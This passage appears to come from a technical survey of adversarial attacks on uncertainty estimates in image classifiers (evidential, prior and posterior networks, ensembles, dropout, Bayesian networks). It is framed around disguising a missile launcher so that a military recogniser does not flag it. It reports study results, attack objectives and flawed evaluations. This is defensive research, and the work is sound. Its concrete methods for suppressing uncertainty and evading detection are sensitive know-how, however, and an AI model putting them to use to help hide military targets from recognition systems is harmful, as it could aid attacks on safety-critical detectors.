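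As in softmax training, this loss applies only to the training images, so it doesn't keep evidence low for a launcher they don't include. Sensoy and colleagues describe how a network might learn that a large circle is evidence for the digit 0, although a 6 can contain the same circle. If the training data has few counterexamples, the network may keep producing this misleading evidence. Wheels could mislead the vehicle recogniser in the same way, and an attacker can look for any pattern that does.

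Prior networks deal with the missing examples by adding unfamiliar images to the training data. For a familiar image, the usual target is an α of 10 for the correct class and 1 for every other class. For an unfamiliar image, the target is 1 for every class, which means no evidence. Malinin and Gales improved the results in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* by reversing the direction of the divergence that measures how far the output is from the target.

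An army could train a prior network on its photographs of foreign vehicles, but the network would still have to generalise to vehicles the army has not photographed. Nandy, Hsu and Lee also found that even a prior network often gives much the same output for an unfamiliar image as for a familiar one that could belong to several classes, in which case the blurred tank and the launcher would again be hard to tell apart.

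### Early claims of robustness

Sensoy and colleagues claimed a significant improvement both in detecting unfamiliar inputs and in withstanding adversarial attacks, but they tested the two separately. For unfamiliar inputs, they trained a network on five CIFAR-10 classes (dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks) and tested it on the other five, which include cars. It was much more uncertain about these images than dropout, a deep ensemble and several Bayesian networks, but the researchers had not altered the images to lower that uncertainty.

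The test of adversarial robustness used the fast gradient sign method, which changes an image in a single gradient step to make the correct label less likely. The attacks were applied to familiar images of digits and of the five CIFAR-10 classes. Dropout kept the highest accuracy on attacked digits but was overconfident when it was wrong, while the evidential network was very uncertain about its wrong predictions. The comparison excluded the deep ensemble because its training had included attacked images.

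This is a weak test because the attacks, like those on the landmine classifier, were designed only to cause a wrong label. A single-step attack may also leave an image near a class boundary, where uncertainty is high anyway.

Malinin and Gales also claimed improved adversarial robustness for prior networks. They trained the networks to assign high uncertainty to attacked images, so that label attacks would be easier to detect. Charpentier (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Independent and Non-Independent Data*, describes their test as brief, with attacks aimed at changing the label. It remained an open question how either kind of network would treat an unfamiliar object that an adversary had altered.

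### Four Dirichlet models under attack

Kopetzki and colleagues took up that question in a study that Charpentier co-led. They compared four networks that output a Dirichlet distribution:

- the evidential network of Sensoy and colleagues;
- a prior network, with CIFAR-100 as its unfamiliar training images when the familiar ones were CIFAR-10;
- a posterior network, which bases its evidence on the estimated density of the training data around an image's internal features;
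- a distilled network, which learns to reproduce the spread of an ensemble's predictions in one pass.

The study used two image sets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, and two tabular data sets. It covered more than 138,800 combinations of model, data set, attack, radius and random seed. The radius is the largest Euclidean norm allowed for the change to an input. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and an attacker spreads the change evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a radius of 0.5 shifts each value by about 2 of 255 brightness steps, and a radius of 4 shifts it by about 18.

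The first tests used attacks on the predicted label. If uncertainty could be used to detect these attacks, attacked images would have higher uncertainty than clean ones. On CIFAR-10, the evidential network's AUC-PR for distinguishing attacked from clean images stayed between 42% and 49% at every radius, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. The posterior network had the best result of any model, 67% at a radius of 0.2. At a radius of 4, its score fell to 31%, almost the lowest possible value, because the attacked images now looked more familiar to the network than the clean ones. In one example, a network labelled an altered image of a frog as a deer or a bird with at least as much total evidence as it had for the original.

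These attacks used PGD. When Kopetzki and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method instead, detection was mostly better, which helps explain why Sensoy and colleagues obtained a favourable result with that method.

The uncertainty attacks used PGD to lower the differential entropy of unfamiliar images, which were house numbers from SVHN. The table gives the AUC-PR, in per cent, for separating the SVHN images from unaltered CIFAR-10 images.

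| Radius | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | 80.3 | 58.2 | 46.5 | 34.6 | 28.0 | 23.9 | 21.0 |
| Prior | 54.4 | 40.7 | 30.7 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 15.7 | 15.4 |
| Posterior | 81.8 | 60.5 | 40.7 | 23.3 | 21.8 | 19.8 | 18.1 |
| Distilled | 82.8 | 72.0 | 57.2 | 20.8 | 15.6 | 15.4 | 15.4 |

The figures for a radius of 4 come from the 2020 preprint. Charpentier reprints the other figures unchanged in a dissertation chapter based on the 2021 published version.

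The standard test sets contain 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and 26,032 house numbers. If the familiar CIFAR-10 images are the class to be found, guessing scores about 28% rather than 50%, because the groups differ in size. Ranking every pair wrongly scores 15.4%, which is exactly where the scores of two of the models stop falling. The evidential network could therefore still partly separate the groups at a radius of 0.5, could not separate them at 1, and beyond that ranked the house numbers as more familiar than the CIFAR-10 images.

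Attacks in the other direction were even more damaging. When Kopetzki and colleagues altered the familiar images to look unfamiliar, the evidential network's AUC-PR fell to 21.7% at a radius of 0.5. An adversary may therefore find it easier to flood operators with referrals than to hide a launcher. Performance also fell when the attacker had no access to gradients and instead tried ten random noise patterns, keeping the one with the greatest effect.

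House numbers are very different from the images used to train a CIFAR-10 network. The tabular data are closer to the launcher problem, because the unfamiliar examples came from classes that Kopetzki and colleagues had left out of the training set. On Sensorless Drive, a set of measurements from electric motors, attacks with a radius of 0.1 cut the evidential network's AUC-PR from 66.5% to 38.7%.

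The posterior network's score on the same data fell from 74.5% to 32.1% at a radius of 0.5 but rose to 99.4% at a radius of 4. Kopetzki and colleagues suggest that the network's density estimate works better on tabular data, which may explain why the attack had difficulty. But the higher score at the larger radius is a sign that the attack's search failed, as with the ensembles that Zeng and colleagues attacked, rather than that the network is robust.

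The attacks were again digital, the images were tiny, and none of the data came from a radar or thermal sensor. An army therefore cannot learn from the study how large a change would suppress the flag on its own sensors.

### Robust training and its certificates

In the preprint, Kopetzki and colleagues also tried to make the four networks more robust by adding altered images to the training data. They checked the results with certificates from randomised smoothing, a method that bases the flag's decision on many noisy copies of an image. Each certificate proves that the decision will stay the same if changes to the image are within a certain radius. For each network, they chose the threshold that best separated familiar from unfamiliar validation images.

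The table shows the evidential network's results for the largest amount of noise used. "Certified correct" means the decision was right and had a certificate.

| Added to the training data | CIFAR-10 images certified correct | House numbers certified correct | Certified wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.1% | 94.3% | 82.8% |
| Images with random noise | 63.9% | 85.6% | 34.2% |
| Label attacks | 2.4% | 100% | 95.6% |
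| Uncertainty attacks | 1.0% | 99.8% | 97.9% |

A network trained on uncertainty attacks appears almost perfect at recognising unfamiliar images, but only because it rejects nearly everything. In the field, such a system would send almost every ordinary tank to an operator. With less noise, the network trained on label attacks certified 84.2% of the CIFAR-10 images as familiar but only 8.4% of the house numbers as unfamiliar, so it would probably accept most launchers. Random noise gave the best balance, though Kopetzki and colleagues found no setting in which a network did equally well on familiar and unfamiliar images.

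An image is certified wrong if the flag's decision is incorrect and the certificate proves that no small change would correct it. Kopetzki and colleagues consider these cases worse than adversarial examples. The certificate guarantees only that the decision is stable, not that it is correct. A launcher that the recogniser wrongly accepts as familiar could therefore have a certificate too, and an engineer who took certificates as a sign of safety would trust that wrong decision more because of it.

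The percentages in the last column seem to refer to familiar images that the network rejected. In every row, and for the other three networks, these percentages and the percentage of CIFAR-10 images certified correct add up to between 93% and 100%. The last column therefore measures guaranteed false alarms, and doesn't show how many unfamiliar images the networks accepted with a guarantee.

In the published version, Kopetzki and colleagues concluded that adversarial training has a minor effect and that median smoothing makes the models significantly more robust. Median smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the median of their uncertainty scores. It also gives upper and lower limits on how far an attack can move that median. To find the worst performance an attack could cause, Kopetzki and colleagues assumed that the score of every familiar image reached its upper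 limit and the score of every unfamiliar image reached its lower limit.

The test used equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, so random guessing would give an AUC-PR of 50% and the worst possible ranking 30.7%. The smoothed evidential network scored 87.1% without an attack. When the house-number images were attacked at a radius of 0.1, it scored 58.8%, with a guaranteed minimum of 34.1%. At a radius of 0.5, the guaranteed minimum was 31.7%, only one percentage point above the worst possible score, so the guarantee ruled out almost nothing.

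The two accounts of this defence differ in tone. In the later dissertation, Charpentier describes the gains from smoothing and adversarial training as small, and the robustness of uncertainty estimates as "still unsolved".

### Comparing transformed copies of an image

Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou (2025), in *Quantifying Adversarial Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning using Conflict Resolution*, proposed a defence that engineers can add to an evidential network without retraining it. They call it Conflict-aware Evidential Deep Learning, or C-EDL. It relies on the idea that an attack tuned to one exact arrangement of pixels may have a different effect once the image changes slightly. The method has four steps:

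1. Make several copies of the image, each with a transformation that should not change its class.
2. Run every copy through the network and record the α values.
3. Compute a conflict score C between 0 and 1. It rises if the α value for a class varies between copies, or if a single copy supports several classes at once.
4. Average the α values over the copies and multiply them by e^(−δC), where the designer chooses δ.

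Suppose three copies of the attacked launcher give 36, 10 and 2 units of truck evidence, and the third also gives 14 units of howitzer evidence. The average α values are 17 for truck, 5.7 for howitzer and 1 for each of the others, so the vacuity is 0.16. If the conflict is large enough to shrink these values to a quarter, the vacuity rises to 0.65, above the threshold of 0.5. The truck probability remains 69%, because scaling all the values equally doesn't change their proportions. Scaling can also push the vacuity above 1, in which case it is no longer a share but can still be used as a score.

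Barker and colleagues set a threshold for each network and measured the share of images it accepted. The table compares an ordinary evidential network with C-EDL, using MNIST digits as the familiar images and PGD with a Euclidean limit as the attack.

| Unfamiliar images | Digits accepted | Unaltered unfamiliar images accepted | Attacked images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 96.6% → 94.2% | 2.5% → 2.0% | 52.2% → 15.5% |
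| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 95.4% → 92.4% | 3.2% → 1.9% | 20.9% → 3.0% |
| Handwritten characters (EMNIST) | 92.7% → 89.9% | 10.7% → 8.9% | 7.8% → 1.4% |

With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and house numbers as the unfamiliar one, the share of attacked images accepted fell from 20.0% to 1.25%. However, the ordinary evidential network accepted only 67% of CIFAR-10 images at its threshold. A recogniser that referred a third of known vehicles to an operator would be of little use, even if it missed very few launchers.

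Most of the improvement on MNIST came from averaging over the copies. In the clothing test, the network accepted 15.5% of attacked images with the conflict score and 16.4% when Barker and colleagues left it out, a difference smaller than the variation of about 6 points between runs. They also tested the median smoothing of Kopetzki and colleagues, which reduced the accepted share in this test only from 52.2% to 48.8%.

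An adaptive adversary would optimise the image against all the transformed copies and the conflict score together. Sehwag and colleagues did something similar when they designed printed signs to work from many angles and in many lighting conditions. The C-EDL results don't establish that the attack was adaptive in this sense, and the EMNIST figures suggest that a much stronger attack was possible. C-EDL accepted 8.9% of the unaltered EMNIST images but only 1.4% of the attacked ones. If the attacked images were altered copies of the same set, the attacker would have got more of them accepted by leaving them unaltered. The low acceptance rates may therefore be due as much to the weakness of the attack as to C-EDL's defence.

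### Does vacuity measure a lack of knowledge?

Some researchers doubt that evidential networks measure epistemic uncertainty, even without an adversary. By definition, epistemic uncertainty shrinks as relevant data accumulate. But in a prior network, the designer fixes the training target. With an α of 10 for "truck" and 1 for each of the other three vehicles, S is 13 and the vacuity is 0.31, whether the training set contains a hundred truck images or a million. The target therefore does not reflect the number of similar examples, although the word "evidence" suggests that it does.

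Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) summarise earlier critiques, including one about proper scoring rules. A loss is proper if forecasters get the best expected result by reporting the probabilities they believe. Cross-entropy is proper for class probabilities, because the labels show how often each class occurs. A Dirichlet distribution also represents the network's uncertainty about those probabilities, and critics have argued that no proper rule exists for this kind of uncertainty. Training images have labels such as "truck" but no correct probabilities against which to check the spread of the distribution.

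One of the losses that Sensoy and colleagues considered shows the difficulty. For a truck image, it is

L = ln S − ln α_truck = −ln p_truck

This loss depends only on the predicted probabilities, so α values of 37, 1, 1 and 1 give the same loss as 370, 10, 10 and 10, although the vacuity is 0.10 for the first set and 0.01 for the second. The preferred squared-error loss does depend on S, the sum of the α values, but its variance term always shrinks as S grows if the probabilities stay the same. The penalty on evidence for wrong classes then limits S. The designer sets the weight of that penalty, so the vacuity for a real truck is partly a design choice.

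The best argument for these networks is that they often work. The evidential network scored 80.3% on unaltered house numbers, far above the 28% for guessing. A novelty flag only has to rank unfamiliar objects above familiar ones, which doesn't require a correct measure of ignorance. Shen and colleagues note that earlier critiques didn't explain this success and covered only some of the loss functions in use. They address both gaps by working out what representative evidential methods learn and re-examining why they detect unfamiliar inputs well.

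The critique matters more when there is an adversary. If low vacuity required many similar training images, a launcher's crew would have to make the launcher look like the trucks in the training set. The loss doesn't impose this requirement, so the crew can use any pattern that produces evidence.

A posterior network partly addresses the problem by tying the evidence to the density of the training data. But it measures that density in its internal features, and an attacker can move those features towards a dense region without making the object look like a truck. In tests by Kopetzki and colleagues, an attack radius of 0.5 reduced its AUC-PR on house numbers from 81.8% to 23.3%, which is worse than guessing.

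## Ensembles, dropout and Bayesian networks

Ensembles, dropout and Bayesian networks estimate uncertainty by comparing the outputs of several networks, whereas an evidential network uses the output of only one. The compared networks all fit the training images, so they give similar outputs for a familiar truck. Training doesn't make them give similar outputs for an unfamiliar missile launcher, so their outputs should differ, and a novelty flag can use that difference as its score. An attacker has to make the networks' outputs agree to suppress the score.

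A deep ensemble is the simplest version. Engineers train several networks, often five, from different random starting weights and average their probabilities. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Each pass switches off a random selection of its units, so 30 passes give 30 slightly different predictions. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, the posterior, which favours weights that fit both the training data and the designer's prior assumptions. Its prediction is an average over that distribution:

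p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, ω) p(ω | D) dω ≈ (1/M) Σₘ p(y | x, ωₘ)

Here D is the training data, ω is the weights, and ω₁ to ω_M are samples from the posterior. Nobody can solve the integral exactly for a deep network, so every practical method approximates it. Researchers often treat dropout and deep ensembles as rough ways to draw these samples.

### Splitting the entropy

Let p̄ be the average prediction of M networks, or members. Its entropy is the total uncertainty, which has two parts:

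H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + I

The first part is the average entropy of the individual members, which is high when each member's prediction is uncertain, as with a blurred tank. The second part, I, is the mutual information between the label and the weights, or how much the correct label would reveal about which weights are right. It is high when the members' predictions disagree. More data could resolve that disagreement, so I measures epistemic uncertainty.

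Suppose an ensemble has five members and two classes, "truck" and "tank". The table gives the probabilities the members assign to "truck" and the resulting entropies in nats.

| Image | Three members | Two members | Average | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred vehicle | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Unaltered launcher | 90% | 10% | 58% | 0.680 | 0.325 | 0.355 |
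| Launcher, partial attack | 90% | 60% | 78% | 0.527 | 0.464 | 0.063 |
| Launcher, full attack | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0 |

Total entropy is nearly the same for the blurred vehicle and the unaltered launcher, but disagreement differs clearly between them, which is the argument for using it as the flag. But the full attack reduces disagreement from about 0.36 to zero and leaves the ensemble 95% confident that the launcher is a truck.

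The partial attack shows a weakness of relying on disagreement alone. It only moves the two dissenting members from 10% to 60%, which leaves total entropy high but cuts disagreement by more than four fifths. A defender could require both scores to be low, but the full attack would still succeed. Smith and Gal (2018) point out in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* that disagreement can never exceed total entropy, because it is one of two parts of that total and neither can be negative. An attacker who drives total entropy towards zero therefore removes the disagreement too, without having to compute it.

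Many detectors use the variance of the members' probabilities instead of the mutual information. Smith and Gal showed that this variance is the first term in a series expansion of the mutual information. For the unaltered launcher, the variances for the two classes sum to 0.31, close to the exact mutual information of 0.355. Switching between these scores would therefore give a defender little extra protection.

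### Why one change can move every member

An attack on an ensemble of five networks would have to fool all five at once. The earlier logistic model, in which changing each of 1,000 pixels by 0.05 raised the logit by 2.5, helps to show how much protection this gives.

If five such models have weights with unrelated signs, the attacker can move each pixel in the direction that raises the logit in most of them. For any one model, this direction is right for about 69% of pixels and wrong for the rest, so all five logits rise by about 0.94. To raise each by 2.5, the attacker needs a budget of 0.133 instead of 0.05, or 2.7 times as much. With 31 unrelated models, the factor would be about 7. The required budget grows only with the square root of the number of models.

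Engineers usually train the members of an ensemble on the same images, with the same architecture and loss, so the members learn to rely on many of the same patterns. Their gradients then point in similar directions, and a change that raises the truck logit in one member tends to raise it in the others. Dropout predictions are even more alike because they all come from one set of trained weights.

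Attacks that transfer between separately trained networks are evidence of these shared directions. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) trained two dropout networks on different subsets of the MNIST digits. Attacks built on one network fooled both the other network and its uncertainty check 90% of the time. A moderately larger change to the images raised the rate to 98%. An enemy with photographs of the same kinds of vehicle could try the same approach without seeing the defender's network, although digits are a far easier case than vehicles.

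### Early hopes for dropout

In 2017, several groups reported that uncertainty could expose adversarial attacks. They reasoned that an attacked image lies away from the natural images used to train the network, so a Bayesian network should be uncertain about it. *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* (Li and Gal, 2017) reported that dropout networks were more uncertain about attacked digits than about ordinary ones. *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning* (Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae, 2017) reported the same result for four Bayesian methods, and noted that random noise raised uncertainty in much the same way. The attack in that paper took a single gradient step and was designed only to cause a wrong label.

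In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) turned the idea into a detector that runs an image through a dropout network many times and rejects it if the variance of the predictions is too high. When Carlini and Wagner tested the detector on MNIST with two older attacks, it caught 96% of attacked digits with fewer than 1% false alarms. When they used a stronger attack that still took no account of the detector, the detector caught 75% of attacked digits and 95% of attacked CIFAR-10 photographs.

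Carlini and Wagner next tried to defeat the detector. Their first attempt combined the classifier and the variance score in one objective, and the detector still caught 60% of the attacked images. A tester who stopped there might have concluded that the defence worked fairly well. Carlini and Wagner traced the attack's failure to its objective. Gradient descent could not balance the variance against the other terms, because the variance depends on probabilities that change over several orders of magnitude.

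They replaced the objective with one that never mentions variance. The attacker draws K random dropout versions of the network and, for a chosen class t, minimises the sum of their losses:

ℓ(x′) = Σⱼ max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zⱼ(x′)ᵢ − Zⱼ(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Zⱼ(x′)ᵢ is the logit that version j gives to class i. Each term falls as the logit for class t rises above the highest logit for any other class, and stops falling once the gap reaches κ. The attack therefore concentrates on the versions that haven't reached that margin. When every sampled version classifies the input as t, almost any new version will too, and the variance is low.

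This attack succeeded 98% of the time, but it needed larger changes than an attack on an undefended network. On MNIST, the average Euclidean distance rose from 2.05 to 3.68, close to where people would begin to notice. On CIFAR-10, it rose about fivefold to 1.1, which is still invisible. If pixel values span a range of 1 and the change is spread evenly, that is about 5 of 255 brightness steps. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors and considered this detector the only one they had not completely broken. They explained that the attack needs larger changes because it has to work on every random version of the network, which is about as hard as transferring an attack to a network the attacker has never seen.

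All of these attacks started from familiar images and had to cross a class boundary before they could lower the variance. The crew of an unfamiliar launcher can skip that step, so the fivefold increase probably overstates how well dropout would protect against them.

### Holes in the uncertainty

Smith and Gal tested a dropout network on images unlike its training data. They trained a second network to compress MNIST digits to two numbers and to turn any two numbers back into an image. They then plotted the dropout network's uncertainty on the resulting two-dimensional map of possible images. The uncertainty scores were sensible near the real digits. Further away, the map had "holes", regions where the images were essentially nonsense but the network was very confident. For example, it classified one meaningless shape as a 2 with high confidence.

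Smith and Gal attributed the holes to the way dropout approximates the posterior. Many different settings of the weights can fit the training data, and the posterior has a peak around each group of good settings. Dropout explores the neighbourhood of one peak, so the versions of the network it produces resemble each other and may all extrapolate in the same wrong way. When Smith and Gal combined several dropout networks trained from different starting points, some of the holes disappeared. They warned that such an ensemble matches the true posterior only if the peaks are about equally important and training finds each about equally often.

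An attacker would want to move an unfamiliar object into one of the holes. A companion paper, *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (Gal and Smith, 2018), described an attack that searches for them without using gradients. An army could reduce the number of holes with an ensemble, but the five-model ensembles that Ledda and colleagues attacked still rejected familiar images before unfamiliar ones.

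Smith and Gal also compared how well entropy and mutual information detect label attacks on photographs of cats and dogs, a more realistic test than digits. They used a large pretrained network, applied dropout only near its output, and averaged 20 passes. Across three attacks at two budgets, mutual information had an AUROC between 53% and 73%. Entropy scored between 5% and 48%, so the network was usually less uncertain about attacked photographs than about the others. The comparison seemed to favour mutual information, though Smith and Gal did not consider dropout alone a convincing defence.

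Even the modest advantage for mutual information turned out to come from faulty code. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, examined the program and found three errors:

- The test included photographs with random noise as examples that the detector should accept. The program cut their pixel values off at 1 although the values ran to 255, which made the noisy photographs nearly identical and gave them very low epistemic uncertainty. The detector got credit for accepting them.
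- The network kept adjusting itself to the statistics of each batch of images, and the program tested clean, noisy and attacked images in separate batches. The batch statistics could therefore give away which kind an image was.
- The attack software applied softmax to outputs that were already probabilities. A second softmax turns 95% and 5% into 71% and 29%, which flattens the loss and weakens the attack.

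With the errors corrected, the detector did no better than rejecting images at random, and mutual information had no advantage over total entropy. Feng and colleagues then attacked the network with dropout switched off, which removed its randomness, and used the resulting images as the starting point for an attack on the uncertainty of the full dropout network. The two-step attack cut accuracy to 2% and also fooled the detector.

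### Low uncertainty at almost no extra cost

By 2018 there was also evidence that an attack could produce a wrong label, high confidence and low uncertainty at the same time. In *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018) looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier more than 95% confident in the wrong class, with uncertainty no higher than for the original image. They expected the uncertainty of a Bayesian neural network to be too uneven for this search, so they built the attacks on a Gaussian process classifier, a Bayesian model with a smoother response, then tested them on Bayesian neural networks.

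The attacks always succeeded on the Gaussian process, although confidence often ended just below the target, at about 94.8%. Limiting uncertainty barely increased the size of the change. In the task of distinguishing the digit 3 from 8, the average change was 0.030 with the limit and 0.029 without it.

The Bayesian neural networks were also confident about many of the images they misclassified, and their uncertainty was often low. But when attacks built on an ordinary neural network caused errors, uncertainty was generally high. A substitute model that represents uncertainty may therefore be more useful to an attacker than an ordinary one. The study used spam messages and pairs of digits or items of clothing, and fitted the Gaussian process to only 750 examples, so the result may not extend to a recogniser with many classes.

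Positive results have continued to appear. *Adversarial Examples Detection with Bayesian Neural Network* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2021) compared the distributions of outputs from several hidden layers and reported strong detection, even of attacks customised against the method. The detector adds random noise to the weights of an ordinary network instead of inferring a posterior, so Feng and colleagues excluded it from their investigation. It also looks for familiar images that have been attacked, which is a different task from recognising a launcher that an adversary has disguised.

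### Dropping the requirement for a wrong label

Ledda and colleagues describe an attacker whose goal is to change a model's uncertainty, whether its prediction is right or wrong, to mislead the person or software that relies on the prediction. One of their examples is a system that estimates crowd size for the police. In bad light its count may be too low, and a wide confidence interval would normally warn officers not to trust it. An attacker who narrows the interval can make a dangerous undercount look reliable without changing the count.

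As with a single model, the attacker can make smaller changes by reinforcing the class the ensemble already predicts. To bring all five members to 95% for "truck", the attacker has to raise two logits by 5.1 and three by 0.7, a total of 12.5. For "tank", the attacker has to shift three logits by 5.1 and two by 0.7, a total of 16.9.

Ledda and colleagues also attacked semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel. A military system might use this to outline a vehicle against its background. Lowering the variance of each pixel separately was hard along the edges of objects, where the label has to change abruptly and uncertainty is naturally high. They therefore designed an attack that pushes every pixel towards the same class, so that no edges remain. This suits an attacker who wants a vehicle to blend into a field, but it would be less useful for a decoy, which has to keep a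 recognisable outline.

### Attacks on unfamiliar images

Feng and colleagues ran the most direct test of using Bayesian networks to flag unfamiliar images. They mixed equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images and altered only the unfamiliar ones, using 40 steps of PGD to lower total entropy. The attacker had full access to the network and sampled ten settings of its weights at each step. The maximum change per pixel was 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for FashionMNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

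The study covered four ways of approximating the posterior. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws samples that approach the exact posterior if run for long enough, and researchers regard it as the gold standard. Dropout needs the least computation. The other two are variational methods, which fit a simpler distribution to the posterior, one by working with the network's weights and the other by working with the functions the network computes.

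The score was average selective accuracy, which is the accuracy on the inputs that remain after the system rejects the most uncertain ones, averaged over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. Every unfamiliar image that the system accepts counts as an error. The table shows the score, in per cent, before and after the attack.

| Method | Digits, with clothing as unfamiliar | Clothing, with digits as unfamiliar | CIFAR-10, with house numbers as unfamiliar |
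|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 83.9 → 47.2 | 77.6 → 45.1 | Not tested |
| Dropout | 83.9 → 20.0 | 77.1 → 21.4 | 77.5 → 15.3 |
| Variational, weights | 83.9 → 18.0 | 75.3 → 16.8 | 79.2 → 15.3 |
| Variational, functions | 84.1 → 15.5 | 76.8 → 15.2 | 80.5 → 15.2 |

Random rejection would score 50%. Feng and colleagues give 12.5% as the lowest possible score, but that assumes accuracy falls in a straight line as the system rejects more images. If a perfectly accurate classifier rejects a share r of all images, all of them familiar, its accuracy on the rest is (0.5 − r)/(1 − r). Accuracy reaches zero when r is one half, and the average over all rejection rates is 0.5 − 0.5 ln 2, or 15.3%. The CIFAR-10 networks ended at that minimum. After changes of at most 8 brightness steps per pixel, they rated almost every house number as more familiar than almost every genuine CIFAR-10 image.

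Because this score is calculated by rejecting a fixed share of the images, the attack made the systems reject familiar ones instead. In a fielded system that flags images above a fixed uncertainty threshold, the familiar vehicles would keep their old uncertainty values and pass as before, and the disguised launchers would pass too. The operator would see no increase in referrals that might reveal the attack.

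Testing with only a single-step attack would have made the CIFAR-10 networks look safer than they were, because it left their scores at 73% to 78%, only slightly below their scores without an attack. Zeng and colleagues also used a single-step attack when they recorded rising rejection rates for ensembles.

Arce and colleagues attacked the whole predictive distribution of a small Bayesian network trained on MNIST with a variational method. They used letters from notMNIST as the unfamiliar images and altered each one to bring the network's prediction as close as possible to a chosen target distribution. This target put 100% of the probability on one class, so its entropy was zero.

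The gradient of the loss is a ratio of two averages over the posterior. Both averages can be computed exactly for a five-member ensemble, but a Bayesian network has infinitely many possible weight settings, and estimating the averages from a few samples gives a biased ratio. Arce and colleagues corrected the bias by varying the number of samples at random and weighting the results so that the errors cancel on average.

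A simpler attack, aimed at the average prediction, had a similar effect on the letters. At a Euclidean budget of 0.5, the simpler attack nearly removed the difference in entropy between letters and digits. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that budget allows an average change of about 5 brightness steps per pixel. Raising the entropy of digits was easier than lowering that of letters, the same asymmetry that Kopetzki and colleagues found in evidential networks.

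The supplement applies the simpler attack to a deep ensemble by treating its members as samples from a posterior. This required only a minor change to the algorithm, so an attacker doesn't need a separate method for each estimator. The supplement plots the result as a curve but gives no numbers, and the tests by Ledda and colleagues are stronger evidence of how far an attack can lower an ensemble's uncertainty.

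### When the attacker knows only part of the system

Arce and colleagues also studied attackers with partial knowledge, using wine data instead of images. A Bayesian network predicted a wine's quality from 11 chemical measurements, and a dishonest winery altered the measurements to try to raise the estimate from about 1.4 to 3. The table shows how far the estimate remained from 3 at a budget of 0.5.

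| What the attacker lacked | Remaining error |
|---|---|
| The network's architecture | Almost none |
| The four least informative measurements | 0.43 |
| Two thirds of the training data | 0.73 |
| The four most informative measurements | 1.36 |

The system was well protected when the attacker didn't know the most informative measurements, since the error of 1.36 was only a little below the initial gap of about 1.6. Not knowing the architecture made almost no difference. If the result carries over to military recognisers, it would suggest that keeping the sensor and its training images secret is more useful than hiding the network design.

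The defender did better in a second experiment, a simple linear regression in which the attacker had neither the defender's data nor its prior. The attacker tried to increase the predicted uncertainty while keeping the mean fixed, and failed at every budget. In neither experiment did the attacker try to make an unfamiliar input look familiar, so they offer only indirect evidence about hiding a launcher.

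### Would exact Bayesian inference resist?

Supporters of Bayesian methods can reply that these attacks defeat poor approximations of the posterior, and that a network with the true posterior would resist them. There are two theoretical arguments for this.

Gal and Smith proved that an idealised model has no adversarial examples if it meets two conditions. It must treat images as the same if they differ only in ways that don't matter, such as a shift in position, and it must give a low-confidence prediction for anything far from the training images and their harmless variations. The proof assumes a continuous two-class classifier, no ambiguous training images and, informally, no training error. Continuity keeps the prediction from changing much near a training image, and the second condition keeps confidence low for images far from all of them.

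Their definition of an adversarial example includes inputs far from the training data that a model classifies with high confidence, so the theorem applies to uncertainty suppression. But for those inputs, the second condition already assumes the result a buyer would want to establish, and whether a real network meets that condition is an open question. The first condition is also hard to meet for vehicles, since the model would need to recognise a truck from any angle, in any weather and under mud or netting.

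Gal and Smith tested the theory by using HMC on synthetic digits for which they could calculate each image's probability. Uncertainty was higher for less probable images, and attacked images were improbable. These results support the argument in a setting far simpler than photographs of vehicles.

The second argument comes from Carbone and colleagues, who showed in 2020 that, with unlimited data, the gradients an attacker would follow vanish for a Bayesian network on natural images. Feng and colleagues accept the mathematics, but the result applies to images like those in the training data, and an unfamiliar launcher is by definition not like them.

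In experiments by Carbone and colleagues, HMC networks classified 97% of attacked MNIST digits correctly, which appeared to confirm the theory. Feng and colleagues found that the code averaged the gradients of many networks instead of computing the gradient of their average prediction, which makes the attack weaker. Very large logits also caused numerical errors that set many gradients to zero, and the attack again applied softmax twice. With these faults corrected, accuracy under attack was 2.2%.

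HMC's results on unfamiliar images suggest that poor approximation explains part of the problem. Under attack, HMC scored 47% on digits, compared with 15% to 20% for methods that need less computation. Part of that lead may come from the attack, which sampled only ten weight settings at a time and might have worked better with more. HMC still did worse than random rejection. Feng and colleagues could run it only on a network with about 100,000 parameters because larger ones would need a supercomputer, so it is impractical for a recogniser with millions.

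The remaining failure could still be due to approximation, since no finite run of HMC gives the exact posterior. But exact inference can also fail if the model's assumptions are wrong. Suppose a linear model separates trucks from tanks using two features, visible wheels and a launch tube. The training data include many wheels, so the posterior for the wheel weight has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of only 0.2. They include hardly any tubes, so the posterior for the tube weight has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2.

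| Launcher | Wheel feature | Tube feature | Mean logit for "truck" | Standard deviation | Average probability of "truck" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels covered | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4.0 | 50% |
| Wheels exaggerated | 5 | 2 | 10 | 4.1 | 99% |

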